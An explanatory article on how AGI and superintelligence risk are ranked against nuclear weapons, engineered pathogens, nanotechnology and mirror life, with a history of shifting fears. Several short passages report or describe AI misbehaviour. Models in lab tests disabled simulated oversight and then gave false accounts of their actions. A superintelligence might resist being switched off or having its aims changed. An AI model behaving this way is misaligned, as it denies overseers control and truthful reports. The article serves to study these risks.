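# How the risk from AGI and superintelligence is ranked against other dangerous technologies

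## What is compared when AGI risk is set against other technologies?

Since the middle of the twentieth century, people have built, or begun to plan, several technologies that could kill a large part of humanity. Governments, charities and researchers have limited money and staff for making these technologies safer, so they compare them. They compare artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work, with nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and some technologies that nobody has yet built.

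Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell warned in the 1950s that nuclear weapons could end the human species, and founders of computing such as Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener raised the possibility of losing control of machines. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) traces the start of serious academic study of these dangers as a group to a 2002 article by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2023, many leading technologists signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, without ranking the three.

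### AGI and superintelligence

A single AGI could do the work of a bookkeeper, a translator and a laboratory chemist about as well as trained people do. Narrow AI does one task or a few similar ones, such as playing chess. Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI that greatly exceeds people in almost all intellectual work. A machine that could plan better than any military staff and do better research than any university would qualify. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is still narrow AI, because it can only play chess.

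The breadth of a system's abilities and their level are separate measures. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026), Musser illustrated this with the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. He also reported that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google complained that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence.

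Even careful users define AGI in different ways. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and tests for this in ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory among the weakest areas. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review largely drafted by language models and checked by the researchers, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define AGI as the ability to do most economically valuable work at or above human level, and describe it as a family of related concepts. The choice of concept greatly affects forecasts. In one survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

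After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, Jensen Huang, both said in effect that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither gave a definition or a test. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that Elon Musk declared in November that superintelligence was here, and that the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* notes that superintelligence has no agreed technical threshold either. So "AGI risk" can mean a danger from machines now on sale or from machines that may never exist, depending on who is speaking.

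### How large the harm is

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the field, explains that writers set different lower limits. One proposal counts any disaster that kills at least 10 million people or costs at least 10 trillion dollars. The Global Challenges Foundation sets the threshold at deaths of 10% of the world's population, roughly 800 million people today, and most forecasting studies use that higher figure. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed between 1% and 5% of the people then alive, which meets the 10-million threshold but is well below 10%.

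Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An asteroid ten kilometres across, like the one that struck 66 million years ago, might kill everyone. A worldwide tyranny that no later generation could overthrow might kill few people, but it would still count because the definition includes the loss of what humanity could have become. Extinction is very hard to cause, because the cause would have to reach virtually every person in every environment where people live and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or have children.

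The philosopher Toby Ord's category of "existential risk factors" falls between ordinary harm and existential risk. An existential risk factor may not destroy humanity's future itself, but it makes something else more likely to do so or weakens the response. The standard example is war between great powers, which might leave most people alive and still push governments to develop worse weapons.

### How the harm comes about

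A threat model describes who or what causes a harm, by what means, through which steps and with what result. One example is the "stealth" pandemic that ÓhÉigeartaigh draws from earlier work, in which a group with apocalyptic aims releases a modified pathogen. The pathogen causes no symptoms during a long incubation period, so most of humanity carries it before doctors notice, and civilisation collapses when people fall ill. Critics can dispute each of these steps, and governments can try to block them. Computer security specialists use "threat modelling" more narrowly, to mean the search for weak points in a particular system.

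Two threat models dominate the debate over AI. Misuse is harm caused by people who deliberately use a technology to do it, as when a criminal has a language model write thousands of convincing fraudulent emails. Loss of control is harm caused by an AI system that pursues aims its operators did not intend and that keeps doing so because they cannot stop it. In the extreme version, a highly capable system alters the Earth's environment to serve its own goal, evades attempts to switch it off, and causes human extinction because it is indifferent to human survival.

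The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) names three conditions for loss of control: the system must have the capabilities to undermine human control, it must tend to use them that way, and people must deploy it with enough access to do damage. Researchers have produced small versions of the second condition in contained laboratory tests, where some models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then gave false accounts of what they had done. Much of the dispute among experts is over whether such behaviour would grow into the catastrophic kind. The report lists the lack of detailed threat modelling among the gaps in the evidence.

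Misuse and loss of control can overlap, since a person might deliberately build or instruct a system to escape control. Some harm fits neither category. Governance researchers speak of structural risk when AI changes the conditions under which people act, for example when rivalry between states leads each to skip safety work.

### The rival technologies

Seven other technologies recur in these comparisons.

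- Nuclear weapons could kill hundreds of millions of people directly. The larger fear is nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight for years and harvests fail.
- Engineered pathogens are viruses or other agents that people have modified to spread or kill more effectively than natural ones. The fear is a pandemic that begins with an attack or a laboratory accident.
- Mirror life means organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in all known life. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards mirror bacteria, which they thought would probably evade both predators and the immune systems of people, animals and plants.
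- Molecular nanotechnology, or atomically precise manufacturing, would assemble objects atom by atom. It remains theoretical, and the fear is of cheap new weapons in great numbers or of machines that copy themselves without limit.
- Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. People fear killing on a large scale by small groups, and battles that escalate faster than commanders can follow.
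- Code-breaking quantum computers would defeat much of the encryption that protects bank transfers, state secrets and control systems. The harm would be theft, espionage and disruption.
- Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, most often in proposals to spread particles in the upper atmosphere. Critics fear disturbed rainfall, conflict over who sets the temperature, and rapid warming if the work suddenly stopped.

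Writers on existential risk usually list nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and AI that does not share human aims. They also treat mirror life and molecular nanotechnology as possible existential risks if someone builds them. Calling a risk existential does not mean that extinction is the expected result. ÓhÉigeartaigh judges that nuclear war would be unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would badly weaken the world's ability to meet other threats. On engineered pathogens, he cites Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who thought extinction extremely unlikely but could not rule it out. In both cases, the stronger argument for calling the risk existential is that disasters could combine, or that civilisation could collapse and never recover.

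Autonomous weapons, quantum code-breaking and solar geoengineering are discussed mainly as risk factors, and not usually as existential risks on their own. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, for example, say an AI arms race could draw money into autonomous weapons and raise the chance of war between the states involved.

### Three ways in which AGI loses its place

Displacement occurs when another technology, or a narrower AI risk, replaces AGI risk in public debate, research or policy. The term covers three different events.

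Another technology may take AGI's place because someone argues that it should. For example, a foundation might read the 2024 warning about mirror bacteria, conclude that a ban is urgent and achievable, and fund the effort from its AGI budget. Opponents could then examine the foundation's reasons and respond to them.

A comparison may replace AGI with a narrower AI danger, such as military use, criminal misuse, cyberattack or unreliability. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023), the scientist Gary Marcus wrote that his immediate worry was "Mediocre AI", meaning unreliable systems that huge numbers of people use and that companies connect to other software. He argued that a machine's access to the world matters more than its intelligence, since a fool with the nuclear codes could do more damage than a genius without them. The change of subject is easy to miss because the argument is still about AI.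 For example, a government can spend more on "AI safety" without spending anything on loss of control.

But concern about present systems displaces concern about AGI only where it takes time, money or political effort that AGI would otherwise have received. Marcus also called current models a dress rehearsal for later ones that may be harder to control. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen accept that some of the risks proposed from AGI are valid, and ask existential risk researchers to study existing AI as well.

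Attention can also shift without any argument. When a war begins, for example, newspapers may give it their front pages, and a minister's advisers may put aside a paper on superintelligence that they had meant to finish. No one has compared the two dangers or decided that AGI matters less, so the drop in coverage is not evidence that the worry about AGI was weak.

### Attention and priority

The attention a threat gets is how much people discuss and fund it, which can be seen in budgets, staff numbers and column inches. Its priority is how much they would discuss and fund it if they followed the arguments for ranking one threat above another. Two competent people may argue for different rankings.

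The space a report gives to a danger may not reflect how serious its contributors think the danger is. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls military AI an important part of the subject but excludes it because its contributors chose to study civilian uses. Counting pages would put military AI at zero, although the contributors did not claim that it was a minor danger.

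Priority does not depend on likelihood alone. Sarma and colleagues compare planning for AGI with planning for a crisis over Taiwan or an attack like the one on 11 September 2001. Defence planners prepare for such events even when they think them improbable, because the consequences would be grave. Sarma and colleagues also note that two officials may accept the same forecast but make different choices because they have different aims, options and tolerance for risk.

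Marcus doubts that ranking helps much, and calls it "a bit of a red-herring". He points out that sepsis kills fewer people than cancer, but nobody concludes that doctors should stop treating sepsis. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to ignore every danger below the top of the list. It is less help to a funder who has one grant left and must turn down a worthwhile project.

### Why "more dangerous than AI" has no fixed meaning

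The claim that nuclear weapons are more dangerous than AI is easy to defend if the harm in question is the death of a tenth of humanity, the period is the next twelve months, and "AI" means chatbots used by fraudsters. More than 12,000 warheads existed in 2023, and one team of climate modellers estimates that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill over 5 billion people, mostly through famine. A rival team expects less soot and a milder outcome, but fraud committed with chatbots has no comparable way of causing hundreds of millions of deaths.

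The comparison changes if the harm is extinction, the period is the rest of this century, and the AI is a superintelligence outside human control. ÓhÉigeartaigh considers nuclear war unlikely to end the species directly, and describes loss of control of AGI as the AI scenario most directly linked to extinction. Someone who expects such a superintelligence within decades, and doubts that anyone will know how to control it, has good reason to reject the claim. Someone who expects none before 2100 can still defend the claim, but the argument then depends on how AI research will progress, and the number of people a warhead can kill no longer settles it.

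## Which technologies have been feared most, and why did the order change?

For about four decades after 1945, people who feared for the survival of civilisation worried mainly about nuclear weapons. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) traces this fear through the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* uses to show how close its experts think humanity is to catastrophe. The *Bulletin* set the clock at two minutes to midnight in 1953, after the United States and the Soviet Union had tested hydrogen bombs, and at 17 minutes in 1991, after the Cold War. It formally began to count climate change in 2007 and later added "disruptive technologies" such as AI and biotechnology. By then, other writers had been arguing about such technologies for two decades, and for much of that time they feared tiny machines more than AI.

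### Machines that copy themselves

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed the "assembler", a device that would build things by positioning reactive molecules precisely. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, recalls that Drexler hoped for perfect products without pollution, something close to immortality, and the settlement of the solar system. An assembler could also copy itself. If every machine made one copy per round, one machine would become more than a thousand after ten rounds and more than a billion after thirty.

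Drexler based his warning on that arithmetic. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, quotes his warning that artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than solar cells could crowd out real plants, and that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days. This scenario became known as "grey goo". It could happen by accident, because a machine that could feed and copy itself outdoors would only have to escape.

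In the same chapter, Drexler named thinking machines alongside replicating assemblers as basic threats to life on Earth, but the public remembered the grey goo scenario. Drexler explained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004) that he had sketched a worst case because he feared readers would be too taken with the benefits, such as a cure for cancer, to think about the risks.

### Joy ranks new technologies above the bomb

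Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. He argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species (Dixon, 2000, in *Manifest Technology*). Kurzweil (2000), an inventor who disagreed with Joy's remedy, thought the warnings were not entirely new and attributed the attention they received to Joy's credibility.

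Joy rated these technologies as more dangerous than nuclear, biological and chemical weapons for two reasons that Karin (2000) identified in a reply: they are more accessible, and they can replicate themselves. A nuclear bomb requires rare material and a large industrial plant, and it explodes only once. A modified virus or a free-living nanomachine would make copies of itself. A small group might then do the damage that only a great power could do with nuclear warheads.

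His remedy was relinquishment, an agreement not to develop the most dangerous technologies. The Register (2000) reported that he wanted a verification regime like the one for biological weapons. That was a weak precedent because the 1972 treaty against biological weapons has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme in breach of it.

Kurzweil thought the technologies were inevitable and argued for ethical guidelines and oversight. An essay in Communications of the ACM warned that a broad ban would leave all the expertise with the least responsible people, such as terrorists. It supported a narrower rule from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, that engineers should give up only machines able to replicate in a natural environment. Karin asked why Joy had named only these three technologies when ordinary computing had already created moral problems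 such as the loss of privacy.

John Seely Brown, chief scientist of the Xerox Corporation, and the social researcher Paul Duguid made the most thorough reply. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) said that Joy had left society out of his argument. They gave the example of nuclear power. Futurists in the 1950s had expected a small nuclear plant in every home, but protesters, regulators, treaties and the neighbours of damaged reactors then greatly slowed the industry. They also accused futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", meaning that forecasters treat all the later steps as trivial once someone has taken the first. They accepted that simulations had shown nanotechnology devices to be feasible in theory, but said that no one had laid out a detailed route from simulation to working systems. Worries about robots also seemed premature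 to them, because robots could not learn in any significant way.

### Bostrom's list of 2002

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) ranked the dangers, which Joy had not done. He had presented an earlier version at a Foresight Institute gathering, and he suggested in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios* that it might become one of the institute's own papers. The fear of nanotechnology and the academic study of existential risk therefore shared an audience from the start.

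Bostrom ranked the ways in which intelligent life on Earth might suddenly go extinct, roughly from the most to the least probable. His first six were:

1. deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. nuclear war
3. the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living
4. a badly programmed superintelligence
5. a genetically engineered pathogen
6. accidental misuse of nanotechnology, or grey goo.

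He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first because a destructive nanomachine seemed much easier to develop than a defence against it. Regulators would struggle to find the makers, who would need neither rare isotopes nor large factories. Two rival states with the technology would also have strong incentives to build up weapons and to strike first in a crisis.

Superintelligence received one short paragraph. People might give such a system a mistaken goal, and its greater intelligence might let it pursue that goal even if doing so harmed them. If told to solve a mathematical problem, it might turn all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device and kill the person who asked.

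Bostrom could point to a real case of an engineered pathogen. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice had accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. They soon published the work, and Bostrom found it hard to see how anyone could contain such information. He ranked grey goo lower because engineers could prevent it in several ways, for example by making the self-replicating machines depend on a chemical that does not occur in the wild.

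Bostrom offered the order as a basis for discussion, not a firm claim, and it covered only sudden extinction. He also discussed flawed superintelligence among futures in which some form of advanced civilisation survives but realises very little of what was possible, so its fourth place understates how much AI concerned him.

A year later Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, brought the subject to a wider readership with *Our Final Century*. Beard and Bronson quote his estimate that present civilisation's odds of surviving to 2100 were "no better than fifty-fifty". Rees also applied Joy's point about small groups, mainly to biology. He offered a public bet that by the end of 2020 "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event.

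### The dispute over assemblers

Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist and leading advocate of nanoscale research, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that Drexler's assemblers could not work. Smalley had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, which are cage-shaped carbon molecules. In December 2003, *Chemical & Engineering News* printed four letters between him and Drexler, with an introduction by Baum.

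Smalley had two objections to a machine that handles atoms one at a time. To control a reaction, it would have to hold every atom near the reaction site, but its "fingers" would also be made of atoms, so there would not be room for enough of them. The atoms would also stick to the fingers, and the machine could not release them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His assemblers would position whole reactive molecules, as enzymes and ribosomes (the protein-building machinery of cells) do without fingers.

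Smalley wrote that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, so a machine that relied on them could not make anything that is chemically unstable in water, and it could not make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. A machine that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that nobody had found.

Drexler answered that his design was mechanical, not biological. He described factories in which computers, conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together in a chosen alignment and keep them from meeting anything else. Smalley accepted that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. He thought very few products could be made reliably this way.

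Smalley and Drexler also disagreed about the effects of discussing danger. Smalley was a leading proponent of a national nanotechnology programme and, according to Baum, believed that talk of dangers threatened public support for it. After reading essays by Houston schoolchildren, nearly half of whom assumed that self-replicating nanorobots were possible, he told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." Drexler thought that false claims of impossibility would not calm the public for long, and that the potential for abuse was a reason for the United States and its allies to do the research first.

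Several observers thought Smalley had not proved his case. Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, quoted in KurzweilAI's *CRN analyzes Drexler-Smalley debate* (2003), concluded that Smalley had failed to show why the technology could not work. Phoenix was hardly neutral, since he wrote a paper with Drexler the next year. The New Atlantis (2004) also maintained that no one had sustained a scientific case against Drexler's version. But Smalley could weaken the fear without proving the technology impossible, because he had asked for an account of the chemistry and Drexler could point only to theory and simulations.

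### The turn to nanoparticles

In Britain, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering studied nanotechnology in 2003 and 2004, when newspapers were full of stories about grey goo. A member of their working group recalled in Physics World that a remark by the Prince of Wales had led to banner headlines about nanorobots transforming the planet. Many participants at a workshop for the study thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible, according to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003). Some worried more about nanotubes and other tiny particles that might harm health in unpredictable ways.

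The Royal Society's final report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, published on 29 July 2004, called for immediate research into how nanoparticles affect health and the environment, and for rules to limit exposure. In public discussion, "the risk of nanotechnology" had recently meant the end of life on Earth, but it could now mean damage to a factory worker's lungs. The new concern was real and regulators could act on it, but acting on it would not address the concerns Drexler and Bostrom had raised. The subject changes in the same way when a debate about AGI becomes a debate about unreliable chatbots.

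Drexler also played down grey goo that year. In "Safe exponential manufacturing", he and Phoenix argued that a factory does not need self-copying machines. They said a desktop device with fixed parts would be simpler and more efficient, so no one would have a reason to take on the difficult engineering of a runaway replicator. Drexler called grey goo "an obsolete distraction" and wished he had given it a duller name. He still said that physical law did not forbid runaway replication, but he thought the main danger was what people would choose to do with powerful technology under economic and strategic competition.

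### Why nanotechnology lost its place

Scientists rebutted only some of the fears about nanotechnology. Phoenix and Drexler gave good reasons to expect no accidental grey goo, but Bostrom had listed that danger sixth and had already explained how engineers could avoid it. He had listed deliberate misuse first, and their paper did not rule it out. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004) took a middle position, describing grey goo as "probably wide of the mark" but suggesting that a radical form of the technology might still bring great benefits.

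*A Matter of Size* (2006), the US National Research Council's review of the federal National Nanotechnology Initiative, also left open whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. The passages reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* neither endorse Drexler's idea nor dismiss it. The reviewers found it very difficult to predict how reliable such systems would be, saw no experiments that could support a prediction, and recommended that researchers conduct some.

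A bigger reason for the decline in fear of nanotechnology is that the feared machines have not arrived. In 2000, Brown and Duguid thought useful nanosystems were probably decades away, and nobody has yet built a general-purpose assembler. Research promoted as "nanotechnology" produced better materials, coatings and electronic components. These did not grow into anything like Drexler's factories, so worried readers had no new reason for alarm as the years passed.

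Some of the people who had worried about nanotechnology also moved to AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, set out the argument for doing so in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He argued that a system much more intelligent than people could invent other technologies, including molecular nanotechnology, and use them to act on the world at its own speed. People who fear nanotechnology therefore have a further reason to fear AI. Yudkowsky added that a superintelligence with the right aims could help humanity deal with the other threats.

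Yudkowsky also answered the complaint that nobody can calculate the risk from AI. Astronomers can estimate the yearly chance of an asteroid strike from records of past impacts, but there is no such record for AI. Yudkowsky thought this made AI more worrying, because there are no figures to show that the danger is small. That is a fair reply to someone who treats an unknown risk as zero, but it does not show that the risk is large. People could have made the same argument about nanotechnology in 1986.

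The argument from tools also depends on what can be built. If Smalley was right about chemistry, even a superintelligence could not build an assembler, but it might still design a pathogen or take control of existing weapons. Yudkowsky could accept this, because his conclusion requires only that some powerful tool be available.

Nanotechnology stayed on the lists for some time. The same 2008 collection contained a chapter on it by Phoenix and Mike Treder, and participants in an Oxford survey that year rated nanotechnology weapons and superintelligence as equally likely to cause extinction. Bostrom's later paper *Existential Risk* still named biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology and machine intelligence together. Drexler eventually joined Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where he published a long report on superintelligence in 2019. Such moves from nanotechnology to AI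 help explain why attention shifted, but they would have been much less likely if anyone had been close to building an assembler.

### Influenza and superintelligence, 2011 to 2014

Biology rose in the order because researchers made a deadly virus spread more easily between mammals. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported altered forms of H5N1 bird influenza that could pass through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu spreads among people. Natural H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. The researchers wanted to learn whether the virus could become a pandemic strain and what warning signs to look for. Critics feared that the new strains might escape from a laboratory or that someone might copy them.

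In December 2011 an American advisory board on biosecurity asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to withhold details of the work. In January 2012 leading influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause that ended up lasting about a year. The board reversed its decision in March 2012 after reviewing revised manuscripts, and the journals published both papers in full that year. The American government stopped funding some research of this kind in October 2014 and resumed in December 2017.

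The outcome supported Bostrom's doubt that anyone could contain what open biology produces. The mousepox result had been an accident in a virus that does not infect people. The influenza teams had used public money to make their strains deliberately, from a virus that does infect people. Those who wanted to rank engineered pathogens above nanotechnology could now cite laboratory work, while assemblers still existed only as designs.

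In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom expanded his single paragraph on AI from 2002 into a general argument for why it could be dangerous. He wrote that intelligence and aims are independent, so a very capable system could pursue almost any goal. Staying switched on, acquiring resources and stopping people from changing its aims would help it achieve most goals. A system that improved quickly enough might gain such a lead that nobody could correct it. Bostrom still treated nanotechnology as a serious danger and hoped that superintelligence would arrive first.

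Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, when progress in AI was already visible. In 2012 a neural network had beaten older methods by a wide margin in a contest to recognise objects in photographs, and technology companies were hiring researchers in the field. Elon Musk recommended the book in August 2014 and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Concern about AI was therefore supported by both a developed argument and visible progress within a few years, while concern about nanotechnology had an argument but no comparable progress behind it.

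### Mirror life

The newest entry, the mirror bacterium, resembles Drexler's first fear. Many molecules of life come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right glove. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make some of the opposite forms, which are useful in medicine because the body breaks them down slowly. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, which would be a living cell with every such molecule reversed.

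On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists published "Confronting risks of mirror life" in *Science*, together with a technical report of about 300 pages. They were mainly concerned that bacteria built from mirror-image molecules could evade the defences that work against ordinary bacteria. Living things detect and destroy bacteria using molecules that fit one another. Immune cells recognise shapes on a bacterium's surface, and enzymes cut its proteins into pieces that the rest of the immune system can use. Mirror-image molecules would fit badly or not at all, so a mirror bacterium might multiply inside a person, an animal or a plant without triggering much of a defence. Outdoors, the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might be unable to infect or digest it. The scientists thought such an organism could cause fatal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including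 humans.

One objection is that a mirror bacterium would starve, since most food also has a handedness. The scientists answered that some nutrients have no handedness and might be enough to live on. They acknowledged considerable uncertainty about how well a mirror organism would grow in nature, but argued that a release might be irreversible.

The signatories included Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota who had worked towards building a mirror cell and then given up that aim. The genome scientists Craig Venter, John Glass and George Church also signed, as did the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter, along with immunologists, ecologists and plant scientists. The group wrote that they had at first doubted that mirror bacteria could be so dangerous. The scientists who knew how to build cells had not studied how immune systems would respond to a mirror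 cell, and the immunologists had had little reason to think about an organism that did not exist. Many of the cell builders changed their minds after the two groups shared what they knew.

They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, unless strong new evidence showed they were safe, and that funders not support work aimed at creating them. They did not call for ending research on mirror-image molecules. Scientists discussed the proposal at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 and at the University of Manchester that September. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee also recommended a precautionary global moratorium on making mirror cells.

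Most of the dissent has been about which research to restrict. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that a complete mirror organism remains far out of reach and that broad restrictions would hold back useful science. The sharpest disagreement is over mirror-image ribosomes, which might make new medicines much cheaper to produce but would also remove one obstacle to making a mirror cell. A researcher can support work on these ribosomes while agreeing that no one should make a mirror organism.

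Smalley's objection does not apply to mirror bacteria. He doubted that a dry, mechanical replicator could do the necessary chemistry, but a mirror bacterium would work in water with enzymes, as ordinary bacteria do. It would require no new principle of chemistry, and it is closer to Drexler's "tough" bacteria than anything nanotechnologists have designed.

### Why mirror life found agreement and AGI has not

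Supporters of a halt to mirror life described how it could cause harm, and others can test parts of that account without creating mirror life. For example, immunologists can study how the body responds to mirror-image proteins, which cannot reproduce. Researchers can also test steps in the account of how people could lose control of AGI, but only on present systems, and they dispute whether the results apply to far more capable ones.

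Few laboratories had any interest in making a mirror cell, and some of the best-known researchers in the field signed the warning. The people building AI, by contrast, disagree about the danger and what to do about it. Many leaders of AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but their companies went on building more capable systems. Other prominent researchers, such as Yann LeCun, reject much of the case for alarm.

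Money explains part of this difference. Almost nobody loses income if mirror bacteria never exist, because chemists can make many mirror-image medicines without them. Agreement weakens once a restriction affects something useful, as the argument over ribosomes shows. AGI would have enormous commercial value, and companies already sell the systems they hope will lead to it, so a halt would cost them present revenue as well as future profit.

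The 2024 group thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. That left time to agree before anyone had a product, a factory or a military programme to defend. People disagree even about whether AGI has already arrived. A halt to AGI development would have to stop work that thousands of people now do, and its supporters would first have to agree on which systems it covered.

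Because of these differences, scientists' response to mirror life is a poor measure of how dangerous it is compared with AGI. Scientists might agree quickly about a moderate risk that costs little to avoid, yet argue for decades about a greater one if avoiding it meant giving up their business. Money doesn't explain all the disagreement over AGI, though, because it is also easier to examine how mirror life could cause harm.

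### Will the fear of AGI fade as well?

Sceptics can argue that the fear of AGI repeats the earlier fear of nanotechnology. Intelligent people predicted a catastrophe from a technology that did not exist, the press took up the prediction, and twenty years later hardly anyone mentions it. Some of the same people then began to warn about AI, and Bostrom had ranked the misuse of nanotechnology above a badly programmed superintelligence as a risk.

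The record should reduce confidence in any precise ranking by this group. Bostrom's 2002 ranking relied on his judgement about machines that nobody knew how to build, and he later changed his emphasis. But he had claimed only that mature nanotechnology would be dangerous, not that it would arrive by 2020. That claim remains untested because nobody has built the technology. People can stop fearing a technology because it hasn't arrived, even though it would be just as dangerous if someone built it.

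Past fears have also faded for different reasons. Some scientists on the wartime atomic bomb project worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere, until physicists showed that it could not. Brown and Duguid argue that Thomas Malthus, who predicted in the 1790s that population growth would lead to starvation, helped to prevent it by warning of it. Fear of nuclear war declined around 1991 as governments signed treaties and removed weapons, but it later returned. Beard and Bronson record that the Doomsday Clock was back at seven minutes to midnight by 2003 and stood at 90 seconds in 2023. A sceptic who predicts that concern about AGI will fade has to say which of these histories it will follow. It would be safe to stop work on the problem only if the danger were shown to be impossible, as it was for the ignition of the atmosphere.

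AGI would most closely parallel nanotechnology if it arrived later than feared. In their reply to Joy, Brown and Duguid were sceptical of both nanotechnology and intelligent machines, for similar reasons. They wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from matching the learning, language and common sense of a five-year-old, and that robots would lack common sense for a long time. Language models now converse fluently and answer examination questions. Brown and Duguid have so far been right about nanotechnology but badly underestimated machines, so what happened to the fear of nanotechnology is weak evidence about the fear of AGI.

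This reply shows that AI has advanced where nanotechnology stalled, but progress in ability does not prove that a system will escape human control. A sceptic who accepts that AGI is near can still argue that engineers will find a safe design, as Phoenix and Drexler did when they replaced the free-living replicator with a desktop factory. Their solution worked on paper because the safer machine was also simpler and more efficient, so no one had a reason to build the dangerous one. Developers of AGI would need a safe design with the same advantage, or a way to make rivals use a safe design when a riskier one performs better.

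## Why does AGI risk lose attention, and does it take attention from other dangers?

Fear of nanotechnology faded while the feared machines remained unbuilt. AGI risk can lose attention even as AI advances, because many people who worry about AI worry more about other things. In October 2026, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor described this in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, as a gap between concern (the worry people express when asked about AI) and salience (how high they rank it among all issues). Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that concern is high, but that only about half a percent of people in Gallup polls name AI, or "advancement of computers/technology", as the most important issue.

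Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. The half a percent who name AI are about five people in a sample of about 1,000 adults, which is too few to show a trend. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most of them have something local in mind, such as a data centre in their community. If so, even fewer are naming loss of control. Someone may fear AI a good deal and still name the price of food, so the low figure does not mean that people think the danger is small.

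### Disagreement about what AGI means

Officials and voters find it hard to prioritize a danger that experts describe in incompatible ways. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, called the competing definitions of AGI "all over the map". Experts also disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, responded to the claim in a *Nature* commentary that AGI was already here, and thought it worked only "if we squint".

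Both answers give a minister a reason to wait, because the warnings look mistaken if AGI has arrived and nothing terrible has happened, and a successor can deal with AGI if it is decades away. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* cites a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They answered before the models of 2026 appeared, and the question covered only one route to AGI, so their answers do not show that they thought AGI was far off.

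Both AGI and the harm it might cause are poorly defined. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that both critics and supporters of warnings about AI use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably.

But vagueness can also attract attention. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology leaders and investors exploit uncertainty about AGI to gain money and influence. Investors can be excited about AGI before anyone has defined it, but civil servants need a definition to write a legal threshold. Disagreement over what AGI means therefore explains slow regulation better than it explains a lack of public interest.

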